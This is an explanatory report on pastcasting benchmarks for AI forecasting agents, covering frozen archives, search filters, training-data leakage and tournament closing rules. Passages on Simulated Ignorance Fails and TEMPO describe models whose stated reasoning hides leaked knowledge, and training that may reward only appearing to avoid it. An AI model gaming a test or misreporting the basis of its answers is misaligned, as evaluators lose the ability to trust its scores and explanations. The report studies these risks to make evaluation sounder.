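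Screening can distort scores even when it catches every leak. Suppose a newspaper reported in March that a merger was about to collapse, then updated the page in June when the merger went through. A forecaster in April would have read the March version and been misled. The screen removes the page because of the June update, so the system never sees the misleading report. As Paleka and colleagues point out, this makes the system seem more skilful than it is. Removing clean pages by mistake has the opposite effect, because the system loses evidence it would have had in April. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. A tester could avoid both by giving the system each page as it stood in April, which requires a frozen corpus or archived copies from before any later update.

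## Frozen web archives and replayed news

A frozen corpus is a stored set of web pages that a tester collected before anyone published the outcome of a question. An agent that can search only those pages sees each one as it was on the day of collection, so it can't see later edits or updates to live prices and related-article boxes. The tester has to collect the pages in advance, but can then repeat the test on the same evidence as often as needed.

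Tao and colleagues recorded live search results for 60 open questions, then ran the same queries again with date filters after the questions were settled. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.224 with the recorded results. With the later results from two of the search services, it scored 0.137 and 0.080. A third service's results gave 0.194, which was not significantly different from 0.224. The model and the queries were the same each time, so most of the improvement probably came from information that nobody had when the questions were open.

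### Three editions of Bench to the Future

FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting and research agents, has produced three editions of a pastcasting test with frozen pages. *Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first, which had 299 questions. Each came with tens of thousands of pages that FutureSearch had saved when it wrote the question. The results seemed comparable to those from forecasting open questions with the live web. But the first edition quickly became outdated, because newer models have training cutoffs later than its questions, so their training data may include the outcomes.

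For the second edition, BTF-2, FutureSearch asked 1,499 questions in October 2025 and resolved them in December. Liptay and colleagues removed questions with ambiguous criteria, doubtful resolutions, or outcomes that someone could have known before the question was asked. The remaining 1,417 questions have about 10,000 stored pages each, roughly 15 million in total. According to FutureSearch, 27.3% of the questions resolved Yes, so forecasting 27.3% every time would give a Brier score of about 0.20. The best single agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.131. FutureSearch's own system, which combines several runs and corrects for known biases, scored 0.119.

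Liptay and colleagues report that BTF-2 can detect a difference of 0.004 between two forecasters' Brier scores. That seems close to the best case, because the narrowest confidence interval among their comparisons extends about 0.0045 either side of the estimate. Two forecasters would have to agree on most questions for a gap of 0.004 to be distinguishable from chance.

BTF-3, the current edition, adds questions with numeric answers and is still growing. Before August 2026, FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reported 1,907 questions, 1,515 yes-or-no and 392 numeric, and Epoch AI lists the same figures. The leaderboard for June to August 2026 uses 2,386 questions, 2,015 yes-or-no and 371 numeric. A forecast by a leading model costs about $1, so one run over the 1,907 questions cost around $2,000, but the scores came back within hours.

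### What RetroSearch blocks and what it lets through

The agents in these tests search with a tool called RetroSearch. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research Bench*, introduced it for a set of 89 web research tasks, and found that agents using it performed about as well as agents on the live web. According to FutureSearch, it handles each query in five steps:

1. It sends the query to Serper, a service that returns Google's current results.
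2. It looks for a saved copy of each result in its own database and in other archives.
3. It drops every result that has no saved copy.
4. A simple language model writes a new snippet for each remaining result, based on the saved text.
5. It returns the list in the format that Google's results normally have.

The server also enforces each question's cutoff date, so an agent can't get a later document however it words the request.

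The saved copies exclude later text that gets past date filters, which El Lahib and colleagues found on many pages. The new snippets also matter, because a search engine's own snippet can come from the current version of the page, and even one line of that version may contain the answer.

But the first step uses today's Google, so later events can still influence which old pages an agent sees and in what order, as Tao and colleagues point out. The third step can also distort a search. If an event made headlines, recent reports will fill most of Google's list and RetroSearch will drop them, leaving the agent with fewer pages than a live forecaster would have had. In principle, a nearly empty list could be a clue that something happened.

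Liptay and colleagues ran an experiment for another purpose that gives a rough idea of how much the ranking matters. They tested four models on BTF-2 in two ways. Each model either did its own research in the archive or, without being able to search, read a summary of research done earlier on the live web. Hints from today's rankings could have helped only when the models searched the archive themselves.

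| Model | Brier score with its own research in the archive | Brier score with the live-web summary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

For three of the models, the two scores differ by 0.005 or less, so any hints in the rankings were probably weak or rare. The summaries may also have been better than what these models would have found on their own, which would hide some of the hints' effect. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better with its own research. Liptay and colleagues think it found information that the summaries had missed. That is plausible, but an agent that searches better would also pick up more hints, and these results don't show how much each contributed.

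### The BTF-3 leaderboard

The table shows FutureSearch's results from June to August 2026. The pooled score combines the Brier score on yes-or-no questions with a comparable score on numeric ones, and each numeric question counts three times as much. Lower scores are better.

| System | Pooled score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's combined system | 0.116 | 0.109–0.123 |
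| Claude Opus 5 | 0.120 | 0.113–0.128 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.132 | 0.125–0.139 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low effort) | 0.135 | 0.129–0.141 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (medium effort) | 0.137 | 0.131–0.144 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.141 | 0.134–0.148 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.142 | 0.135–0.149 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.149 | 0.142–0.156 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.149 | 0.143–0.155 |

Systems can differ significantly even though many of these intervals overlap, because much of the uncertainty in each score comes from which questions happen to be in the set, and a hard set makes every system look worse. FutureSearch therefore also compares systems question by question. On the questions that both answered, its own system beat Claude Opus 5 by 0.005, a significant difference (p < 0.001) even though their intervals overlap. The systems in third, fourth and fifth place are statistically tied.

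A frozen archive controls what an agent can search but not what its model learned in training. Liptay and colleagues noticed that Claude Opus 4.7, whose training cutoff is January 2026, seemed to use information from after October 2025 on BTF-2. Models on the BTF-3 leaderboard have training cutoffs from June 2025 to May 2026, while the questions' start dates fall in late April or May 2026. FutureSearch checked Claude Opus 5, the model with the latest cutoff, and found no sign that it had learned the outcomes in training.

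FutureSearch also wrote the test, uses it to develop its own system, and leads the leaderboard. It acknowledges that a team can overfit a test it keeps using, and treats live contests as the real measure. Its bot came second of 284 in Metaculus's summer 2026 contest, so overfitting is unlikely to explain most of its lead on the test.

### Replaying the news in order

In Bench to the Future, an agent forecasts each question once. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) instead replays three months of news one day at a time. The agent starts on December 24, 2025, with 330 open questions and about 7.1 million articles from Common Crawl News, a collection of dated copies of news pages. It can search the articles, submit or revise forecasts, and move on to the next day. Each new day adds that day's articles and reveals the outcomes of questions that have resolved. The agent has no web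 access and can open only the folders for dates that have passed.

FutureSim also avoids the problem with RetroSearch's first step. It searches its own index with a model that matches passages by meaning. That model finished training in mid-2025, so events in 2026 can't affect which old articles it ranks highly. But FutureSim has a narrower range of sources. It includes articles from 141 news outlets but no social media, which may be why GPT-5.5's forecasts of Nepal's next prime minister slightly lagged the prices on Polymarket.

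Agents answer in their own words, with up to five possible answers and a probability for each. If p(o) is the probability given to answer o, the score for a question is

score = 1 − Σ (p(o) − c(o))²

where c(o) is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for any other. The sum always includes the correct answer, even if the agent didn't name it. Full confidence in the right answer scores 1, submitting nothing scores 0, and full confidence in a wrong answer scores −1. GPT-5.5 did best, but its top answer was right only 25% of the time, and several other models scored below zero, worse than if they had submitted nothing.

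Replaying the news in order shows how well an agent keeps up with it. GPT-5.5's accuracy was 24.8% in a three-month replay, 17.9% when it got no new articles during those months, and 31.2% when it forecast each question separately, one day before the question resolved. So it benefited from the incoming news but made less use of it than it could have.

Goel and colleagues also looked for outcomes that became knowable early. They had models such as GPT-5.5 search the web for each answer and identify the earliest date when public evidence would have made it certain. They used that date as the question's resolution date and dropped questions whose answers were certain before January 1. One such question was which country the Pan American Health Organization would review alongside the United States at a meeting on measles in April 2026. The organization named Mexico in January, but GPT-5.5 judged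 that the answer was already clear on November 11, 2025. Canada had just lost its measles-free status, and the United States and Mexico were the only other countries close to losing theirs.

This works much like retroactive closing but is stricter, because it also excludes answers that a forecaster could have inferred. However, the judgement is made with hindsight, and outcomes often look more certain afterwards than they did at the time. The date also depends on public evidence that the model can find today, so the model could miss a leak that few people noticed.

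Tao and colleagues preserve the ranking differently, by storing results from four search services every two days. At the second collection, 71% of the web addresses were new, so an archive collected once would miss much of what a live forecaster could have read later. But their agents can't try their own searches, because the archive contains only the results of queries planned at the time.

### Replayed markets and a filtered live web

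*Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays Polymarket questions against an archive of 18.3 million Reddit posts and comments from 20 forums, dated January 2024 to January 2026. The agent can read only what users wrote before a cutoff, and the database checks the timestamp of every item it returns. Most of the markets closed after the archive ended, so their cutoff is the archive's last day, January 31, 2026. For the others, the cutoff is the day before the market closed.

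On 216 markets, access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. It did the most harm on entertainment questions, nearly all of which asked whether a song would top a Billboard chart. The agents treated fans' excitement before a release as evidence, while models without search more often assumed, correctly, that most songs don't reach number one.

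The choice of markets probably exaggerates how much search helps. Ye and colleagues kept only markets for which a language model found strong evidence in the archive for the side that won. This excluded markets where the posts favored the losing side, which a live forecaster can't identify in advance. The archive also leaves out posts with few votes, and some votes may have been cast after the event.

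A market can also stay open after its result is out, so pages archived before the cutoff may contain the result. Ye and colleagues write that on topics such as sports and awards, an agent in the right thread can "read the answer back". Some of these forecasts may therefore have been lookups. For at least half of the markets, however, the archive ended 23 days or more before the close, which makes this less likely.

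In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) have agents search the live web instead of a frozen archive. Before the agents see any search result or page, a language model that has been given the true answer removes anything that reveals it or is dated after the cutoff. On 61 past questions from FutureX, a live forecasting benchmark, five models scored between 48 and 69 out of 100 without this filter and between 23 and 35 with it. For example, GPT-5.4 gave Apple's highest share price on January 23, 2026, as exactly $249.41 in all three runs without the filter, but its answers were between $1.49 and $2.99 too high with it.

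Chai and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.92 between scores with the filter and scores on the live benchmark. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the 11 data points come from only five methods, three of which appear three times with the same live score each time.

The filter misses some leaks and blocks some harmless pages. In a sample of 150 searches, it missed 2 of 26 leaks. On one of the test sets, a single agent made about 17 rounds of tool calls per question. If every round were a search and misses were independent, a missed leak would reach the agent on roughly one question in five, though this estimate is based on only two misses. On full pages, the filter missed none of 41 leaks, but about a quarter of the pages it blocked were harmless.

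One of those harmless pages concerned whether the film *Bugonia* would be nominated for the Best Picture Oscar. Variety published its final predictions, which included *Bugonia*, two days before the announcement, when the voting had presumably ended and settled the result. The filter blocked the article as a leak, although Variety was only forecasting and a live forecaster would have been right to read it.

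Chai and colleagues argue that an agent can find similar articles elsewhere, so a wrongly blocked page only slows it down. But a filter that has the answer is more likely to block correct predictions than incorrect ones, so the remaining evidence will tend to favor the wrong answer. The agent also gets an "access restricted" notice when it tries to open a blocked page, and it might learn to treat the notice as a clue.

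### A true leak inside the archive

All these methods are designed to keep out information from after the forecast date, but they don't reliably remove leaks from before it. If an outcome was settled but still secret when the tester saved the pages, one of those pages may reveal it.

The exact date when the pages were saved therefore matters. One BTF-2 question was whether the union of Nigerian university lecturers would start a nationwide strike of at least seven days between October 15 and December 31, 2025. The Claude Opus 4.6 agent read articles from as late as October 21, nearly a week into that period. Because they described a strike in its seventh day, the agent briefly concluded that the answer was already Yes. It then noticed that the strike had begun on October 13, too early to count, and put the probability of a new one at 72%. The union suspended its strike on October 22 and didn't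 start another that year. If a qualifying strike had begun in the first few days of the period, the archive could have contained ordinary news reports of it. Liptay and colleagues removed questions with knowable outcomes, which should catch cases like that, but an outcome that leaked in one obscure place is harder to find.

The Reddit post that named Aubry Bracco as the winner of *Survivor*'s 50th season, about seven months before the May 2026 finale, shows how such a leak could happen. A tester might ask who will win the season, set the forecast date to January 31, 2026, and use a Reddit archive like Hindcast's that also covers the spoiler forum. The post is correctly dated and unaltered, so a date check would not exclude it. An agent that found the post, saw that its author had been right about earlier seasons, and gave Bracco a 90% chance would get an excellent score.

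That agent hasn't cheated. A pastcast is supposed to give a system the information a forecaster could have had at the time, and people did read this rumour and bet on it. Deciding how far to trust an anonymous post also takes some judgement. If the tester deleted the post, the result would not be an accurate reconstruction of January 2026.

But the score would be weak evidence of how well the agent forecasts when nobody has leaked the answer. An archive can also make a leak more useful than it was at the time. In January 2026, the post was a rumour that might have been wrong. A search engine that ranks pages after the finale may favour those that name Bracco over those that name other contestants, so an agent using RetroSearch could see a clearer signal than a live forecaster did. FutureSim's index would not add this advantage. The leak also stays in the archive permanently, so it can help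 every system that takes the test. A developer who tunes an agent on such questions may train it to look for spoilers.

A frozen archive, unlike a live test, lets the tester remove the post that leaked the answer, run the same agent again, and see how much its score on that question depended on the leak. Both results are worth publishing, because the first shows what the agent could have achieved in January 2026 and the second is closer to a measure of its judgement. The tester would also have to remove the false rumours, because an agent that saw only wrong names might do worse than one that saw no rumours.

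The archive would also have to leave out betting prices, since by late January they strongly favoured Bracco. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* blocks prediction-market sites for every agent. That would not be enough here, because Axios reported before the premiere that bettors had already settled on a winner.

Testers need to search for leaks like this only in the archives for questions whose outcome was fixed before the pages were saved. To identify those questions, they need to know when each outcome became fixed. The BTF-2 dataset has columns for the research period, the simulated date and the outcome, but none for that time. One of its questions asked whether the series *Only Murders in the Building* would receive four Golden Globe nominations. The archive for that question could contain a leak of the result only if the voting had ended before FutureSearch saved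 the pages.

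## Telling a known answer from a forecast

Even when an agent can search only a frozen archive, its model may have learned the answer in training. A tester who sees a correct forecast of 97% then has to work out whether it came from judgement or memory.

### How a model comes to remember an outcome

On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose about 318%. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama-3.3-70B only the company's name, ticker symbol and the date July 29, 2020, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down. The model put the probability of "up" at about 99.99%. Its training text almost certainly included later articles about the surge. A tester who shows the model the original headline and asks for a forecast therefore can't tell whether the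 forecast is based on the headline or on memory of the result.

Even if a test uses only questions that resolved after a model's stated training cutoff, the model may have learned some of the answers in later rounds of training. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it identified no meeting. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. (It may have guessed, since the press had already discussed a November visit by October.) The standing instructions that a developer adds to every conversation can also contain news. Those for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the first test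 question.

Testers can also measure a model's cutoff, which is more reliable than asking the model. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about dated news events and looked for sudden drops in accuracy. Grok-4's accuracy dropped for events from late 2024, close to its developer's stated cutoff of November 2024, but when asked, the model gave November 2023. GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy dropped for events from September 2023, ten months before OpenAI's stated cutoff, and the model gave September 2021.

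A drop in accuracy shows where a model starts to know less, which may be well before its knowledge ends. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped in February 2023 and again in December 2024, but it still answered many questions about the months in between. A tester who treated September 2023 as GPT-OSS-120B's cutoff would include questions about ten months that its training data may cover. Models may also refuse to discuss events they know about. An older method avoids refusals by measuring perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text. *Dated Data* (2024) found that several models' perplexity on New York Times articles rose in early 2020, when their web data ended. This method requires access to the model's internal probabilities, which developers of commercial models often don't provide.

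### Asking a model to forget

Some researchers have used older questions anyway and told the model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) with nine models and 477 Metaculus questions, some resolved before every model's cutoff and the rest after. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. If the instruction had worked, the models would have scored about the same on both groups of questions, but it closed only 48% of the gap between them. It closed 91% on business questions and 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

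The later questions could have been harder. Li and colleagues therefore compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, had a Brier score of 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, with a cutoff around the end of the year, scored better, at 0.136. DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions whose answers neither model could have known, so its advantage on the 2024 questions probably came from memory.

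Reading the models' written reasoning would not have revealed the problem. With the date instruction, more than 98% of the reasoning did not mention later events. Models trained specifically to reason mentioned later events slightly less often than the others but had a larger remaining gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067.

Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested models on events that nobody could have predicted from the information supplied, so a model that predicted them must have used later information. They found evidence that models did this when predicting companies' risks from earnings calls and election winners from candidates' biographies. Yan and Tang report in *DatedGPT* that a model predicting risks for 2020 from 2019 earnings calls mentioned "COVID-19" in 6.8% of its outputs, although the term did not exist in 2019.

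Such a test can show convincingly that a model uses later knowledge, but not how much that knowledge improves an ordinary forecasting score, because the outcomes of most forecasting questions are partly predictable. A model may also lean towards risks that the pandemic made important without ever writing "COVID-19". Yan and Tang report that "pandemic" and "supply chain" appeared significantly more often in predictions for 2020 than for 2019.

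The cleanest solution is to train a separate model for each period on text written before it. *DatedGPT* (2026) used such models to pick stocks from news headlines and compared the results with those of the latest model in the same family, whose training text covered the later years. In one family, the average portfolio return was 28.3 basis points (hundredths of a percent) with the separate models and 33.0 with the latest model. But training a model for every period is expensive, and the result does not directly measure how much a commercial model such as Claude Opus 5 has memorized.

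### Four checks on Claude Opus 5

FutureSearch faced this problem with the third edition of Bench to the Future, because Claude Opus 5's training cutoff of May 2026 is close to the questions' forecast dates. The company ran four checks before publishing the model's score.

FutureSearch first asked the model to name the winners of five hard-to-guess events from May 2026, and required an answer each time. The events were the Kentucky Derby, Eurovision, the PGA Championship, the Champions League final and the first round of Colombia's presidential election. The model got all five wrong and also missed the winner of the Masters golf tournament in April. The company concluded that the model's usable memory fades around March.

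This is good evidence that the model doesn't have extensive knowledge of May, since these events got more coverage than the subjects of most forecasting questions. But with only five questions, a model that could recall 30% of such outcomes would still miss all of them about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). A recall probe also shows only what a model can state when asked, and Li and colleagues found that knowledge can affect a forecast without appearing in the text.

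Gao and colleagues offer a way to test whether forecasts depend on memory. For each company and date, they ask the model whether the share price went up or down, or whether it doesn't know, and define

lookahead propensity = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means that the model assigns a high probability to knowing the answer. The average was clearly above zero for years before Llama-3.3-70B's December 2023 cutoff and almost zero immediately after it. The model's forecasts from headlines were more accurate when this value was high. An increase of one standard deviation strengthened the link between forecast and return by about a third, and the effect disappeared for 2024. Unlike a handful of recall questions, this method measures how memory relates to accuracy, but it requires thousands of cases and access to the probabilities behind the model's answers.

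FutureSearch next checked when Claude Opus 5 did best. A model that had learned outcomes should have its largest advantage on questions that resolved close to its cutoff. Instead, Opus 5's lead over the other models was smaller on questions resolving within days of late May than on those resolving six weeks later. Its lead was also flat or slightly larger for questions with later forecast dates. This makes widespread memory of outcomes unlikely, although a few remembered answers would hardly change the pattern.

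The company also counted forecasts made with at least 98% certainty. Claude Opus 5 made fewer of these than most other models on the leaderboard, and it was never both nearly certain and right on a question where every other model disagreed.

Finally, staff inspected the questions on which the model beat the others by the widest margin. Every important source it cited was from before the forecast date and available to all the models. A sample of its search queries contained no terms that became relevant only later. Most of these wins came from correctly doubting that something would happen before a deadline, which FutureSearch considers a sign of research skill. That is plausible, but a model that already knew the event had not happened would also have answered No.

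FutureSearch says it can't rule out that models with fresher background knowledge have an advantage. A model trained on news from spring 2026 can write better searches even if its training data contains none of the outcomes. The models on the leaderboard have different training cutoffs, so this could affect many of the comparisons. For three models whose developers publish no cutoff, the company estimated the date by asking each model about dated events and allowing the answer "unknown".

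Together, the checks make it unlikely that remembered outcomes account for much of Claude Opus 5's score. They can't rule out a small effect, and the model's score differs by only about 0.005 from that of the company's own system, which partly relies on Claude Opus 5.

### What a near-certain forecast shows

Counting near-certain forecasts is easy, but any one of them is weak evidence that the model knew the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model knows the answers to 100 of 2,000 questions, or 5%. It makes near-certain forecasts on 95% of the questions it knows, which is 95 questions, and on 4% of the other 1,900, which is 76. By Bayes' rule,

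P(known | near-certain) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.04) ≈ 0.56

The model is almost 24 times as likely to give a near-certain forecast when it already has the answer. But it makes 44% of its near-certain forecasts without the answer, because it lacks the answer to most of the questions. If it had the answers to only 1% of the questions, just 19% of its near-certain forecasts would be on questions it had the answer to.

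The total number of near-certain forecasts can be more informative. In this example, a model that had none of the answers would make about 80, compared with 171 for the one that had 5% of them. But to interpret the total, a tester must know what is normal for that model on those questions. A model that tends to avoid extreme probabilities could have some of the answers and still make fewer near-certain forecasts than an overconfident model that has none.

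Disagreement with other models is stronger evidence that a model already had the answer. Suppose a model's forecast is nearly certain, correct and different from every other model's on 20% of the questions whose answers it already has, but on only 0.1% of the others. If it has 5% of the answers, it would already have the answer in 91% of such cases. FutureSearch found no such case for Claude Opus 5, which is reassuring.

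Both checks can miss a half-remembered outcome, which might move a forecast from 40% to 70% without making the model look suspiciously certain.

### Estimating the score an honest forecaster would have had

In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) try to measure how much such knowledge improves a score. Their method depends on the forecast date, which they call the as-of date, and the model's later training cutoff. If a question resolved between these dates, the training text may include its outcome.

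Comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its cutoff cannot distinguish leakage from what Zhang and Stadie call recency, a legitimate advantage on questions closer to the cutoff. Models have more information about the period around their cutoff, and that information gradually goes out of date. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so the outcomes could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier half of the questions.

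To separate the two, let g be the time from the cutoff to a question's resolution, negative if it resolved before the cutoff, and let x be a measure of its difficulty, such as the crowd's forecast at the time. Then m(x, g) is the model's average Brier score on such questions, and m₀(x, g) is the score it would have had using only legitimate information. The inflation from leakage is

B = average of [m₀(x, g) − m(x, g)] over questions with g < 0

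adjusted score = measured score + B

After the cutoff, the two scores are the same. Before it, only the measured score m is observable, and Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't determine B. If m is 0.12, B could be anywhere from 0 to 0.88, however many questions the tester adds. Narrowing that range requires some outside reference.

One way to estimate leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions resolved just before and just after its training cutoff. The method assumes that performance without leakage changes gradually over time, while memory of outcomes stops abruptly at the cutoff. If scores suddenly get worse there, the size of the change measures the leakage just before the cutoff. Estimating leakage on much older questions also requires assuming how performance without leakage changed over the whole earlier period.

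The other reference is a second, "clean" model that can't have learned any of the outcomes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tested model scores 0.10 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.15 on later ones, while the clean model scores 0.16 and 0.18. The differences are 0.05 and 0.02, so the estimated inflation is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03 and the adjusted score is 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13. The clean model may be weaker overall, but its score must change between the two groups by as much as the tested model's would without knowledge of the outcomes. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the clean model for a newer Qwen model, the estimated inflation rose to 0.055, although a better-matched comparison showed no significant inflation.

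They also derive how much partial knowledge helps. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction w of the way from the honest probability to the outcome, the remaining error is 1 − w times as large. An honest Brier score of b₀ therefore becomes (1 − w)²b₀, and the saving is

b₀ × w(2 − w)

Moving a forecast from 40% to 70% on an event that happens covers half the distance to 100%, but cuts the Brier score by 75%, from 0.36 to 0.09. As with lookups, the drop in score is largest when the outcome is surprising.

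To test the methods against a known answer, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same 95 million tokens (words or parts of words), but removed the question outcomes from one copy's documents. Questions with no outcome documents showed no inflation, while those with 64 each showed 0.063. The cutoff method found a jump of 0.052 in the copy trained with outcomes and 0.012 in the other. The average inflation per question was only 0.024, so the method detected the leakage but overstated it. One reason was that 83% of the outcomes in the documents were No, which made the model lean towards No on later questions too and worsened its scores after the cutoff.

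Four leading commercial models showed no significant jump at their own cutoffs when compared with other developers' models. Zhang and Stadie also compared one of the four, GPT-5.5, with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made before the outcomes were known. They found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124), which they call a "contamination footprint, not an accusation". The caution is sensible, because only 60 questions fell on the earlier side of the cutoff and jumps at dates with no cutoff reached 0.048.

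Negative results need caution too. In the comparisons with a matched clean model, the tests could reliably detect inflation only if it was at least 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. That is at least ten times the 0.004 gap between the top two systems in the latest Bench to the Future, so leakage too small for these methods to detect could account for a model's place on a leaderboard.

### Checking the reasons claim by claim

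Another approach is to examine the reasons a model gives for its forecast. Zhang and colleagues measure how much leaked claims drive a forecast with Shapley-DCLR, named after a game theory method for dividing credit among contributors. To identify the leaked claims, a model sorts each claim in the reasoning into one of nine types. Some types are enough to settle whether a claim is leaked, and for the rest, a search establishes when the claim first became public.

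The researchers applied this measure to 2,769 forecasting questions. Without search, the leakage rate was close to zero on the 827 questions whose outcomes the three models could not have remembered. On the other 1,942, which resolved before the models' training cutoffs, it was 5.2% for Qwen3.5-35B, 2.7% for Kimi-K2.5 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. The rate therefore rises when models use remembered information. Date-filtered search raised the rates on these older questions to 4.7–13.1%. TimeSPEC, which replaces leaked claims before the final forecast, reduced them to 0.8–1.8%.

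The effect on accuracy depended on the task. The table shows Qwen3.5-35B's results on three further tasks, with the leakage rate in brackets. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Told the date, no search | Date-filtered search | TimeSPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking shares by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020 | 0.704 (26.0%) | 0.724 (73.3%) | 0.613 (12.2%) |
| Predicting basketball players' new salaries | 0.635 (58.5%) | 0.889 (61.7%) | 0.695 (12.8%) |
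| Predicting US Supreme Court rulings | 0.815 (11.7%) | 0.835 (32.5%) | 0.818 (5.9%) |

Removing leaked claims barely changed the score on court rulings, presumably because earlier cases and arguments already contain most of the useful evidence, but it removed much of the apparent skill on shares. Zhang and colleagues say the remaining score of 0.613 is what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic. That seems too generous, because a random ranking scores 0.5 on average and nobody in December 2019 could have foreseen how the pandemic would affect shares. TimeSPEC gives the model only verified claims in its final step, but the model can still use what it learned in training.

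The results of Li and colleagues suggest that a model can write reasoning with no leaked claims and still make a forecast that depends on leaked knowledge. A low Shapley-DCLR therefore shows only that the stated reasons rely little on leaked claims, though a high one is good evidence of a problem.

### Training a model not to use what it remembers

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, try to change the model's behaviour through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of the answers that earn a high reward. For each training question, the model writes several answers that list dated evidence, and a checker counts the claims from after the permitted date. If any answer in the group contains such a claim, the reward for each answer is

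reward = exp(−0.5 × number of leaked claims)

If any answer in the group contains a leaked claim, accuracy doesn't affect the reward. An answer with no leaked claims earns 1, and an answer with one earns 0.61. The reward depends on accuracy only when no answer in the group contains a leaked claim. This stops the model from accepting a little leakage to get a better forecast.

On the same three kinds of task, the training reduced the share of leaked claims in two Qwen models from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. TimeSPEC left fewer leaked claims in five of the six combinations of model and task, but it needs several rounds of searching and checking for each forecast, whereas the trained model answers in one pass. The training works only on models whose weights the tester can modify, which excludes closed commercial models.

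It also rewards a model for *appearing* to use only old evidence. A model could learn to leave later facts out of its answers while still using them to make the prediction. The share-ranking results give some reason to worry about this. After training, Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.630 on the pandemic period. Before training, it scored 0.497, no better than chance, on recent share rankings it could not have remembered. Zhang and Stadie attribute the gap to real skill gained from valid evidence. That is possible because the two periods differ, but remaining memory of the pandemic would also explain the gap.

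### What carries over to live tournaments

In a live tournament, models have normally finished training before the outcomes exist, so they usually have no answers to recall. Recall probes, adjusted scores and TEMPO therefore have little use there. The remaining risk is that an agent finds the answer while searching. Checking source dates won't reveal this, because leaks and legitimate evidence both predate the forecast.

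Counting near-certain forecasts carries over best, because the organiser has every bot's forecasts and the times they arrived. Kalshi noticed the YouTube editor's trades in a similar way, from their repeated success at low odds. If a bot moves to 99% while its rivals stay near 50%, with no relevant news that day, that is a reason to investigate, though the Bayes example shows it is far from proof. Comparing a bot with its rivals also fails if many bots use the same search service and all find the same leaked page.

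The cutoff method could be adapted by replacing the training cutoff with the time each outcome became fixed. If a bot's lead over its rivals suddenly grows on forecasts made after that time, the bot may be looking answers up. But the organiser would need to know when each outcome was fixed, and legitimate evidence often improves at about the same time. A contest with around a hundred questions would also rarely have enough cases, since Zhang and Stadie could miss an inflation of 0.05 even with several hundred.

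Inspecting a bot's sources and searches would be the most direct check, but organisers seldom have those records. Checking each claim in a bot's published comment could catch a bot that openly cites the result. Measuring how much each claim affected the forecast would require rerunning the bot with different subsets of the claims. Organisers that run their own search bots can at least save every page those bots retrieve. The saved pages would show whether the answer was easy to find before the question closed, but not which competitors had read it.

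## How live tournaments schedule, close and void questions

Organisers can rarely prove that a bot looked up an answer, so most of their rules are meant to prevent this by controlling when bots answer and what they can see. Metaculus calls FutureEval "guaranteed leak-proof" on the grounds that nobody knows the outcomes when the models forecast. That is true of questions that close before their outcomes are fixed. For other questions, the guarantee depends on whether the people who know the outcome keep it secret.

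### Closing before the outcome is fixed

In an early draft of its closing policy, Metaculus advised writers to close most questions shortly before "reality input", meaning whatever resolves the question or effectively resolves it. A question about a contest with a known start time would close just before the contest began. Closing later would let people collect free points by entering the result, while closing much earlier would frustrate forecasters and keep them from using the last useful news.

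The draft sets the closing time for an election question just before the results are "determined and made public", which treats the two as simultaneous. For the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize they were four days apart, and the draft does not specify which one counts. The later policy has a similar gap. It lets Metaculus moderators move the closing time back to when the resolution was still uncertain, but does not specify whether that means uncertain to the public or to the committee, which already knew the winner during those four days.

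When the time an answer becomes fixed is known, closing the question by then prevents nearly all lookups. This shortens the forecasting period by only about two days for Tesla's deliveries, but by much more for statistics that take longer to publish. The first official estimate of US economic output usually appears about four weeks after the quarter ends. A question that closed on the last day of the quarter would miss those four weeks, when nowcasting is most useful to investors and central banks.

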